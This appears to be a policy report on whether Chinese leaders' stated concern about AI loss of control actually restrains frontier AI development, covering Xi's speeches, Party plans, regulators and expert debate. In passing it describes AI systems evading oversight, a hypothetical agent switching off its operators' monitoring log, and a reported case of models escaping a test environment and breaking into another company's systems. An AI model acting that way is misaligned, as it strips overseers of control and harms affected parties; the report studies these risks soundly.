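# Does Chinese official concern about losing control of AI restrain frontier development?

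## What would count as restraint, and who decides AI policy in China?

In their AI policy, China's leaders call for both fast development and human control. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its Communist Party, spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity" and, a paragraph later, of ensuring that AI is "always under human control" (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). The year before, he had told the Politburo, the roughly two dozen senior Party leaders who set national policy, that China must "win superiority" in AI and keep it safe and controllable, according to Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

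The demands for control and speed conflict only when control would slow development, as when a laboratory has a stronger model ready and some reason to doubt that it can control it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks that the government sees the tension, insists on both anyway, and has not yet decided how to balance them. If he is right, the speeches alone cannot show which demand will take priority, though conduct might.

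### The terms

Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This is close to the wording in the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review, defines it more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this narrower definition because it covers only catastrophes. An AI agent that kept deleting a company's files after its user told it to stop would arguably meet the European definition but fall well short of the report's.

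Loss of control can be passive or active. In the passive form, people hand over more and more decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until oversight stops working in practice. In the active form, the system itself evades or resists oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 experimental studies bearing on the active form and judged it "weakly plausible". That rating reflects the quality of the evidence, not how likely the active form is, and it covers models only up to mid-2025. The passive form deserves some attention in China's case because a state campaign to spread AI through the whole economy could bring it about without any laboratory doing anything reckless.

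Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and frontier development is the work of building it. Webster reports a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading open Chinese models trail the leading American ones by roughly six months. For China, frontier development therefore means the work of the laboratories closest to the frontier, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

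Most of these companies publish open weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model outside the developer's own app or online service and adapt it to new uses. The developer cannot take the weights back from people who have already downloaded them.

The last term is the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies or unrest, so translators have to pick one. *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, shows how this choice can mislead readers. Xi used the same three-word formula about AI in 2018 and 2025, but DigiChina's translators translated its first word as "secure" in 2018, while a Georgetown University translator chose "safety" in 2025. Someone reading only the English could see a turn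 towards AI safety, although the Chinese wording had not changed. "Controllable" can also mislead, because Xi asked the Politburo for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning free of dependence on foreign suppliers.

### From Party text to company conduct

A sentence in a Party document does not by itself stop a training run. It has to pass through several sets of hands first.

At the top, the Politburo or a plenum (a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee) states the policy line. The Politburo holds a study session on a single subject roughly every six weeks, where an expert lectures, the members discuss, and Xi speaks. In a DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo describes these sessions as Xi's way of signalling his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, doubted there that the 2025 signal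 would speed anything up much, because the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans.

The State Council (China's cabinet) and the ministries come next. Sheehan observes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the State Council issued the major development plans, in 2017 and again with the "AI+" initiative of 2025, while ministries and agencies issued almost all of the regulations. Restrictions therefore usually come from a level below the cabinet, though the leaders above must still approve them.

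The rule on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) is the best-documented case of a Chinese AI policy's path from draft to implementation. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the internet regulator published a draft in April 2023 that would have made developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and output, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed softer wording. Baidu, which had just launched a chatbot, lobbied quietly. The final text of July 2023 adopted many of the scholars' suggestions, and a standards committee known as TC260 then turned it into detailed technical requirements that companies could follow. As required, companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

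Regulators were still softening draft rules after the post-ChatGPT rush, so a strict Chinese draft is weak evidence of what developers will later have to do. In April 2026, the regulator and four other agencies finished a rule on AI companions that narrowed several provisions of the December draft but strengthened the protection of children, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

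Provinces and cities add their own AI policies, mostly to promote growth. Singer and Sheehan call AI+ in its early form a "policy meme", a rallying cry that gave officials a direction before anyone had divided up the tasks. Liaoning Province responded by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027.

Policy can also start from below. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced China's deepfake rule to face-swap videos that caught the public's attention. Concern spread through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020 while regulators took stopgap measures, and the binding rule came only in January 2023. The generative AI rule came eight months after the launch of ChatGPT. So officials can act quickly, at least on a subject they already regard as their responsibility, such as online content.

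The Third Plenum Decision, the Party's reform programme of July 2024, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Singer and Sheehan write that months then passed without a clear sign of any government-connected safety institution. In February 2025 a group of existing institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Sheehan's account makes it harder to attribute the association to the plenum. China did not want to be left out of a new international network of AI safety institutes, and foreign contacts had told Chinese officials that they would need an institute of their own to be considered. Some Chinese experts who did care about safety took advantage of this opportunity.

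### Who does what

Five bodies matter most for the questions that follow.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator: it writes and enforces most binding AI rules, and it runs the system under which companies register models and test them before launch.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's rules and supplies much of the technical work behind them.
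- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, has a large say over funding and computing power and has coordinated AI policy across ministries since 2023.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plans research, funds major national projects and advises the leadership on where the science is going.
- The Ministry of State Security (MSS), an intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber weaknesses. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wants a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks set up swiftly, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported in September.

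The Party holds the real power over these agencies. The CAC doubles as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and the science ministry houses the office of a second Party commission under Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier. How these bodies fit together is partly guesswork. Sheehan, who has studied this bureaucracy for years, calls parts of his own map informed speculation, and nobody has announced the NDRC's coordinating role.

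Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds no Chinese body that both specialises in judging the risks of frontier models and has authority across the ministries. It finds no such body in the United States either. China's new safety association does not test models itself, although several of its members do. An institute that thinks a model looks dangerous therefore has to pass its warning to an agency that can stop the product.

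### A test for restraint

Restraint means that a developer or the state does less, later or differently than it otherwise would, at some cost to itself. Official concern about loss of control restrains frontier development only if three things hold of the same event:

1. Someone delays, withholds, forbids or pays for something.
2. It would not have happened anyway.
3. The reason is loss of control, and not censorship, economics or the supply of chips.

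Restraint requires an action, so speeches and voluntary frameworks don't count. Spending on safety research does count, because money and computing time used for it can't also go to a stronger model.

Restraint has to be measured against what would have happened anyway. A laboratory that lacks the chips for a larger training run gives up nothing by announcing, on safety grounds, that it will not attempt one. Similarly, a ban does not restrain companies if none of them was planning to do what it prohibits.

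Reasons are the hardest part of restraint to establish, because officials seldom publish them and often have several. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou plans to release a model on the first of March, but tests before launch show that it answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests in a way the rules do not allow. The laboratory spends ten weeks retraining it and loses customers to a rival. The tests caused a real and expensive delay, but the reason was censorship, so the delay is not evidence of concern about loss of control. The same ten weeks would count if the model had answered the political questions correctly but, when working as an agent, had switched off the log that lets its operators watch it. Outsiders could not tell the two delays apart, and a notice about "further *anquan* testing" would be true of both.

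A regulator could worry about dissidents and runaway agents at the same time. A fair rule is to count an event as restraint if the worry about losing control would have been enough by itself to cause it. Procedures that officials built for one purpose but could use for another are harder to classify. The CAC designed registration and pre-launch testing to protect its controls on online content, but Sheehan describes its subordinate bodies as having since widened their attention to cyberattacks, AI agents and, in a 2025 risk framework, loss of human control. These procedures make restraint possible, but they count as restraint only when somebody uses them to stop or change a model because of worry about losing control.

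A failed test also does not show that official concern is insincere. Several Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI systems become dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably encounter the danger first, and Beijing may believe that this leaves time to react. A government that reasons this way could be quite worried and still have done nothing so far.

### Where restraint could show

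Training is the earliest stage at which a developer could show restraint. It could decline to build a larger model, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or halt a run when test results turn bad. Outsiders would rarely know. The state can influence training through computing power, which the NDRC helps to plan.

The release of open weights needs separate treatment because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, its risks spread internationally and irreversibly, and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Withholding weights is therefore a real form of caution, but companies also do it for money. In 2026 Alibaba offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through its own paid service, which Webster thinks was most likely a business decision. The company returned to publishing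 weights with Qwen 3.8. Official motives can be just as hard to determine. In July 2026, Reuters revealed that the Commerce Ministry had called in Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting overseas access to their strongest models (CNAS, 2026). A wish to keep technology from rivals would be enough to explain those talks.

Deployment covers where a model runs and what it may do there, such as whether an agent can spend money or access a power grid. Unlike released weights, a service can be withdrawn by its operator, and the CAC's reach is greatest here. But deployment also happens inside laboratories. Developers already use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, according to the Singapore document, so a company might withhold a model from the public and still rely on it every day in its own research.

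The remaining measure is how money, staff and computing power are divided between making models stronger and keeping them under control. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than as research worth doing for its own sake. Several people at the conference blamed American chip controls for leaving too little computing power for testing. That is surely part of the explanation, but a laboratory short of chips still chooses which work to cut.

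## What have China's leaders said about keeping AI under human control?

Chinese leaders wanted AI to be controllable well before ChatGPT existed. At the Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018, Xi told officials to study and prevent the technology's "potential" risks and to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). He and his colleagues have since made their warnings stronger and more specific. By July 2026 Xi was calling for measures against "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in the DigiChina forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026) that she knew of no earlier occasion on which he had used the term specifically about AI. Throughout this period the leaders also kept calling for more AI, often in the same statements.

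### The first statements after ChatGPT

The Politburo first responded to ChatGPT on 28 April 2023, with one sentence in the summary of a meeting about the economy. It told officials to value the development of *tongyong* AI (通用人工智能), create a good environment for innovation and "attach importance to preventing risks" (重视防范风险), but did not specify the risks. *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". The Politburo may only have meant general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, but if the phrase is translated as "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything, it could be read as a commitment to build such a system. In DigiChina's 2025 forum, Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, interpreted the message as a call to balance development with governance.

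Human control came up six months later, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative to foreign leaders at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023. Under the Initiative, developers should make AI more explainable and predictable and ensure that it always remains under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The same sixteen characters appear in Xi's Shanghai speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026).

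The leadership's shift from vague talk of risk in 2023 to explicit talk of human control in 2026 was therefore only partial, because the 2023 Initiative already contained the wording about human control. But that wording was one clause in a diplomatic document that bound nobody in China and also attacked technology monopolies and the blocking of AI supply chains, a fairly obvious reference to American chip controls.

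### A supervision system by 2029

The Third Plenum Decision brought AI safety into the Party's domestic programme. The Central Committee adopted it on 18 July 2024 and gave officials until 2029 to finish its reforms, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). The Decision contains about 300 reforms. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* counted four mentions of AI. One lists AI among the strategic industries that deserve support, and another concerns international cooperation. Generative AI comes up in the passage on the internet and public opinion.

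The Party's promise to "establish an AI safety supervision system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度) is in chapter 13, on national security, in a paragraph about public safety that also covers subjects such as disaster relief, industrial accidents, food and medicines, and biosecurity. In the same sentence, the Party first promises to strengthen cybersecurity.

The placement suggests that the drafters saw AI safety as more than keeping chatbots politically reliable. They had already dealt with generative AI in the passage on public opinion and could have left AI safety there, but they put it with accidents and epidemics. But the chapter is about national security and the closest item is cybersecurity, so the concern could just as well be hostile hackers as AI escaping human control.

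Bit Wise quotes Matt Sheehan's reaction at the time: "Big deal, imho." He thought it was the clearest sign so far that worry about AI safety had reached the top of the Party and that the leaders meant to act on it. NPC Observer gives his view slight support, noting that Xi reportedly told the drafters to leave out measures the central authorities were already carrying out. That would make the supervision system a new commitment, but the drafters did not always follow the instruction.

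Study guides for officials explain some of the reasoning. Publishing houses under the Party's propaganda and personnel departments compiled one of them, CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*, to help officials understand the Decision and carry it out. In August 2024, The Economist quoted official guidance on AI that was blunter than the Decision. It said that China should give up unchecked growth that sacrifices safety, that AI must always be controllable because the fate of all humanity depends on it, and that regulation should come before the harm. The point about growth is the closest any of these texts comes to a call for anyone to do less. However, the guidance is teaching material and gives officials no new power to stop a company.

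The deadline makes the promise hard to check. In the spring of 2025 an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, complained that the supervision system had "yet to bear any substantive fruit", but officials could fairly reply that they had until 2029. That date applies to every reform in the Decision, including those on tax and bankruptcy, so the Central Committee did not choose it with AI in mind. Still, five years is a long time in AI, and a government that expected to lose control of the technology soon would probably have wanted the system earlier.

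### Brakes and accelerators

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, saying that a driver who doesn't trust the brakes cannot press the accelerator with confidence. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries would turn AI into a "grey rhino", a large and visible danger that people ignore.

Taken literally, Ding's comparison implies that a driver with doubtful brakes should slow down, but Ding did not draw that conclusion. He presented safety as what makes speed possible, which lets a government want both without ranking them. The comparison also gives no way to tell whether the brakes are good enough, and no leader has since named a test that a model must pass before its developer may go faster.

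Three months later, on 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* reproduces the official summary in Chinese. Xi's remarks take up about 835 characters of it, divided as follows.

| Subject | What Xi asked for | Share of his remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | A push on research, industry and applications, with better regulation | 25% |
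| Research and chips | Breakthroughs in basic theory, home-grown high-end chips and basic software, AI as a tool for science | 15% |
| Applications and computing power | Innovation led by companies, upgrades for older industries, planned computing infrastructure, shared data | 16% |
| Policy support and talent | Help through tax, procurement and intellectual property policy, AI teaching at every level of education | 17% |
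| Law, risk monitoring and emergency response | Faster lawmaking and ethical standards, systems for monitoring, early warning and emergencies | 13% |
| International cooperation | Help for developing countries, common global rules and standards | 14% |

Research, applications and policy support together take up nearly half of the remarks, and law and risk about an eighth. These shares are a crude measure of priority, because official summaries tend to give each subject a paragraph of similar length. An eighth is still a lot for this kind of document. Wagner and Zhou of Concordia AI point out in DigiChina's 2025 forum that such documents often give safety only a sentence or two. But the request that attracted the most comment, for systems of "technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应), takes up just 19 characters, including its verb and punctuation. The summary's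 headline mentions self-reliance, applications and "healthy and orderly" development.

Xi sounded more alarmed than in 2018, when he had spoken of "potential" risks. He now described the risks as "never before encountered" (前所未遇), which the English versions translate as "unprecedented". He also asked for monitoring and emergency systems for the first time, although Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in AI ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan revised in February 2025. This kind of planning, which suits floods and epidemics, involves watching for trouble, raising the alarm and responding. It would help once an AI system had begun to misbehave, but it does not require developers to show beforehand that a model is safe.

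ChinaTalk found much else unchanged between the two years, including worry about weak basic research and foundational technology, as well as confidence in China's data and large market. By 2025, Xi was emphasizing applications far more and had added a passage on international cooperation.

### A new alarm or an old formula?

Specialists who read the same few hundred characters disagreed about how much Xi's message had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in DigiChina's 2025 forum, called the text Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulatory action soon. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed while the technology had changed completely. Xi did not mention large language models, agents, or AI that might match or surpass people. Wagner and Zhou thought Xi had put more emphasis on existing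 priorities without changing direction. They also thought dangers from frontier models were plausibly on the agenda, though nobody had confirmed it.

Toner's point about the missing words seems the strongest of these. A leader can worry about losing control of advanced AI without saying so, but officials told only of "unprecedented risks" can apply the phrase to fraud, deepfakes or job losses and still claim to be following orders.

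Specialists also disagree about what the choice of lecturer shows. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, is known for his work in computer vision and pattern recognition, and Toner took his selection as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest models. The ChinaTalk contributor noted that the only two experts ever to brief the Politburo on AI had both spoken about its risks. The first, Gao Wen, later co-wrote a 2021 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The Party spends months preparing these lectures, with as many as three rehearsals, so a lecturer is unlikely to surprise Xi.

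Three months after the session, Zheng spoke in public at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that once AI runs its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). He added that companies and countries that rush AI into use may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight. No leader has publicly described the danger of haste so plainly. It is unclear whether the Politburo heard the same warning in April, because nobody has published the lecture and Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by Zheng on the subject.

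Analysts also disagreed about what China is competing for. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw a leadership that regarded falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and described its attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Loke thought that China hoped to win by spreading AI through the economy and was not racing to build artificial general intelligence. If she is right, the leaders could call for human control and be cautious at the frontier without giving up much, whereas any real caution would set back their main aim if Triolo is right. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute expected Beijing to tolerate superhuman AI systems if they were useful and came with basic safety mechanisms. She rejected the idea that the Party would forbid such systems because it could not control them.

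### Li Qiang and the Five-Year Plan

Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second to Xi, opened the same Shanghai conference in July 2025. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reported that Donald Trump had published a plan to strip away AI regulation days earlier. Li called for a global consensus on how to balance development and safety and argued that humanity should always control AI. He also cited Xi's view that the technology was on the verge of explosive growth, according to Geopolitechs (2025). Concordia AI's staff, who heard the speech in person, write that Li discussed some of these subjects in more depth than the official summary suggests. But the government did not publish his full remarks, and the summary closely resembles his speech from the year before.

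The organisers released the Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same day. It opens with phrases from Xi's April remarks, including "international public good", as Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows. Its 13 proposals include shared safety testing, the exchange of information about threats, and more spending on safety research, including interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The spending would be a small form of restraint if the money were provided. But the plan came out in the conference's name, not the central government's, and Concordia AI could not find an agency responsible for carrying it out.

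The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, has far more weight at home. In its proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, the Party called for China to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI applications. One sentence on governance followed, which repeated Xi's April list of laws, policies, application norms and ethical standards but left out the monitoring and emergency systems. According to NetEase's *每日一词*, the proposals also name embodied AI (robots and other machines with a physical presence), quantum technology and nuclear fusion among the new sources of growth. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) describes the final plan as giving priority to frontier technologies, including AI. Ministries and provinces will have to show results against the plan, and its instructions on growth are clearer than those on governance.

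Xi raised the danger again in 2026. On 30 January he chaired a Politburo study session on "future industries" (CSIS, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*), where, according to Arcesati, he warned about loss of control over new technologies in general. About a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have been about technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026). On 8 July, Xi told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

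### Xi in Shanghai

Nine days later Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in person for the first time, and the government published the full text. His fullest earlier remarks on AI were at study sessions, which outsiders know only from summaries.

He made four points to the assembled governments, the first on innovation and openness and the second on risk. On risk, he repeated his April 2025 call for monitoring, early-warning and emergency systems. He had previously ended that call with the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", but this time he said that AI must always be under human control. He finished the point with a complaint about American policy, objecting to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others.

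When Xi described what China itself was doing, he returned to the 2018 formula. He said China was improving its laws and norms to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", so that this "thousand-li horse" (千里马), a legendary horse that can cover hundreds of kilometres in a day, would run both fast and steadily. The stronger phrases all come in passages addressed to the world, which makes it harder to read the speech as an order to Chinese laboratories. State television did give the phrase about human control to a domestic audience, in the headline of CCTV News' *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026).

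In Chinese, Xi said that China gives development and safety equal weight (发展和安全并重). The official English translation, "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", omits the equal weight given to development and makes him sound more cautious than he was.

The English version of Xi's sentence on loss of control, near the end, also loses part of the Chinese meaning. In the English version, AI is "advancing at a staggering speed" and "we must" do several things, including "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence links the two with *yue ... yue* ("the more ... the more"), so that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against losing control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). Xi takes the speed for granted and wants safeguards to keep up with it. He does not suggest that AI should wait for them.

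### Conviction or diplomacy?

Xi also asked governments to take both the "inherent" and "secondary" risks of AI (内生和衍生风险) seriously. Arcesati thinks the distinction may show that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as about what people do with them. But she cautions that "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to politics or cybersecurity, and she sees no clear sign that the leaders share the international safety community's fear of AI whose goals differ from its makers'. Chinese regulators had already separated inherent risks from application risks in a September 2024 framework, according to China Media Project. They classed AI escaping control as an application risk, so Xi's reference to "inherent" risks is weaker evidence that he worries about losing control of AI than it may seem.

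That framework also shows that the idea moved from regulators up to Xi. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) follows the loss-of-control scenario from the regulators' documents of 2024 and 2025 to Xi's speech. Technical committees and their experts had been writing about runaway AI for almost two years before Xi used the term for AI in public. His speech gave their work high-level backing, which matters in a bureaucracy where an official who delays a prestigious product needs to be able to cite someone senior.

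Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group attributes the timing to China's progress. In DigiChina's 2026 forum, she argues that officials saw the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while Chinese models lagged. Now that those models are close to the frontier, she says, officials need to take up other countries' worries if they want to lead global AI governance. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Diplomacy is surely one motive. The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to create a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Michigan Public. But diplomacy doesn't explain Xi's warning of 8 July, which he gave to Chinese scientists he had no need to reassure. Together, the two speeches make it more likely that he means at least part of what he says.

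It is harder to tell whether Xi would give anything up to keep AI under human control, because his Shanghai speech also encouraged open source, and nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China concluded that Beijing was not ready to abandon open models despite its safety concerns, since their popularity gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. She still expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Arcesati was less sure, and is watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

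## Do officials mean runaway AI or threats to Party rule?

Different officials mean different things. Those who can stop a product have mostly worried about information, data and social order. Fear of AI escaping human control is strongest among scientists and policy advisers, some of whom the government consults.

The difference greatly affects how much official concern restrains frontier development. A government afraid of runaway AI would want to know what a model can do before a laboratory runs it, and might have to hold the model back. If officials are instead worried about dissent, such as what a chatbot will tell the public about Taiwan, a laboratory can satisfy them with filters and retraining while it continues to build stronger models.

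### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, gave the political reading in detail in a September 2026 article. According to Caixin, he wrote it for *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), which the CAC publishes, so he was addressing the people who write most of China's binding AI rules. He began with eight points drawn from Xi's statements. In David Cowhig's English translation, the first calls AI a strategic industry, and the second makes innovation the main driving force and security the baseline. Chen then listed six risks, which the finance site JRJ reprinted in Chinese.

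| Order | Area | What Chen fears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and fake accounts to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" |
| 2 | Cybersecurity | Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber help states and groups find software flaws and automate attacks |
| 3 | Secrets and data | Foreign spies harvest data with AI, Chinese users feed sensitive material to foreign products, and outsiders take over open-source agents |
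| 4 | Technological balance | Countries with a lead in AI use export controls and closed systems to hold others back |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions amplify bias and blur responsibility, while the law lags behind |
| 6 | Warfare | AI moves from a supporting role to a key one in intelligence, targeting and decisions |

None of the six is AI escaping human control. The passage on social governance comes closest, because nobody is clearly answerable when a system decides by itself, but Chen treats this as a problem of assigning responsibility. He mentions AI agents in the passage on secrets and data, but there he worries that a stranger might seize an agent's permissions, not that the agent might exceed them.

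Nearly all the other dangers on the list come from people, including foreign officials who restrict technology exports. Export controls are a slightly odd thing to list as an AI risk. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, offered a likely explanation in 2025. She argued that defining AI risk had become an area of international competition, in which countries and companies promote the account of risk that suits them.

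Chen's proposals go beyond the risks he names. As China Daily summarised them, he wants a supervision platform to monitor AI and give early warning, stronger security reviews, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight. A law on research and development could apply to a laboratory before it has a product to sell, which would extend the state's power over frontier development. But Chen also wants more research on AI's basic principles, chips and software, which would speed up development. He does not ask developers to wait in any of these proposals, and Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing was dismissing American calls for a slowdown at the time.

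The missing risk proves less than it first seems to, because Chen is the state security minister. His ministry hunts spies and subversives, and he describes most subjects in those terms, so he could hardly have put anything but political security first on his AI list. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the six threats to China that he named in another essay, from April: foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* reports that, in an earlier article for the regulator's journal, he called online rumour the most prevalent hazard.

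The newsletter AI Safety in China found a hint of concern about loss of control in an April 2025 essay by Chen, because it repeated the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable". The slogan is weak evidence of that concern, since Xi was already using it in 2018 and officials apply it to almost any technology.

### What regulators test for

Tests are better evidence of what officials mean than essays are, because companies have to pass them. The standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025 requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least once a month, according to Alex Colville of China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language. The questions must cover 31 risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and endangering national security.

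One body that helped draft the standard also helped produce sample questions that test whether a model will answer that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that public artwork can be a form of extremism. Colville then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model named some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. He concluded that Beijing's first priority in AI safety is political control, and that a shared vocabulary has misled Western researchers who see Chinese and foreign views converging.

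In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a joint commentary with Arcesati, Creemers traced the leadership's worry about technologies that sway public opinion back to at least 1989. He wrote that managing threats to "regime integrity" came first in Chinese thinking about new technology.

Colville is surely right about what the standard protects, but it is less clear how far his conclusion extends. Officials began work on the standard by early 2024, when the typical AI product was a chatbot, and the obvious thing to test in a chatbot is its answers. They could have different concerns about agents that write and run their own code. An expert China Media Project itself interviewed in 2024 thought Chinese leaders had already shifted from seeing AI governance mainly as a matter of managing opinion to seeing it as a matter of national power.

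Asia Society's August 2026 report on the World AI Conference in Shanghai is closer to Colville's account. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that contacts close to the regulators defined "safety" in practice as security and information control, and paid comparatively little attention to AI's use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He advised foreign governments not to build proposals around loss of control, because such proposals were unlikely to win support, and suggested cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI.

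Paul Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. In the same report, he agrees that *anquan* has usually meant public safety and social stability, but he thinks this is beginning to change. He calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and a leading safety researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". The two accounts can be reconciled because they draw on different sources. Graylin reported what people close to the regulators told him about the rules they work with, while Triolo spent much of his time with the institutes that evaluate models. Even Graylin noticed loss of control gaining attention in some of those institutes.

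### Runaway AI in the state press

Xi's July 2026 call for measures against loss of control is the best official evidence that the concern is runaway AI, but the state press has explained it in several ways. Two days after the speech, Xinhua's commentary described machines that begin to "think autonomously" and algorithms that take part in public decisions. It then listed biased algorithms, filter bubbles and data abuse as the dangers. Xinhua's reporters repeated that AI must not slip out of control and harm human welfare, but added that making AI trustworthy does not mean shackling it.

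The clearest official discussion of runaway AI was an August commentary in *People's Daily* by Meng Fanzhe, published after OpenAI admitted that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems. Meng stressed that the models had carried out the whole intrusion without instructions, and took this as a sign that governance was lagging behind the technology. The worry here was clearly not about dissent. But Meng drew a lesson that suited Chinese developers. Engineers at the victim company had used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack because several closed models had safeguards that prevented them from helping. Meng presented this as proof that open models make everyone safer and did not suggest that Chinese laboratories should slow down.

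Later articles in the same newspaper are vaguer. A November essay opened with Xi's question about how people should live with machines that begin to think, though its subject was network security. On 1 December, a theory-page article called safety and controllability an increasingly important precondition for AI's high-quality development. "Precondition" is a strong word, but the statement could refer to censorship as well as technical safety.

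### Who presses the issue, and who listens?

Several of China's most eminent computer scientists are clearly worried about runaway AI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. In August 2024 The Economist reported that Yao considered AI a greater threat to human existence than nuclear or biological weapons, and that Xi had written to him that June to praise his work on AI. The letter shows that Xi respects Yao, but not that he agrees with him about the danger.

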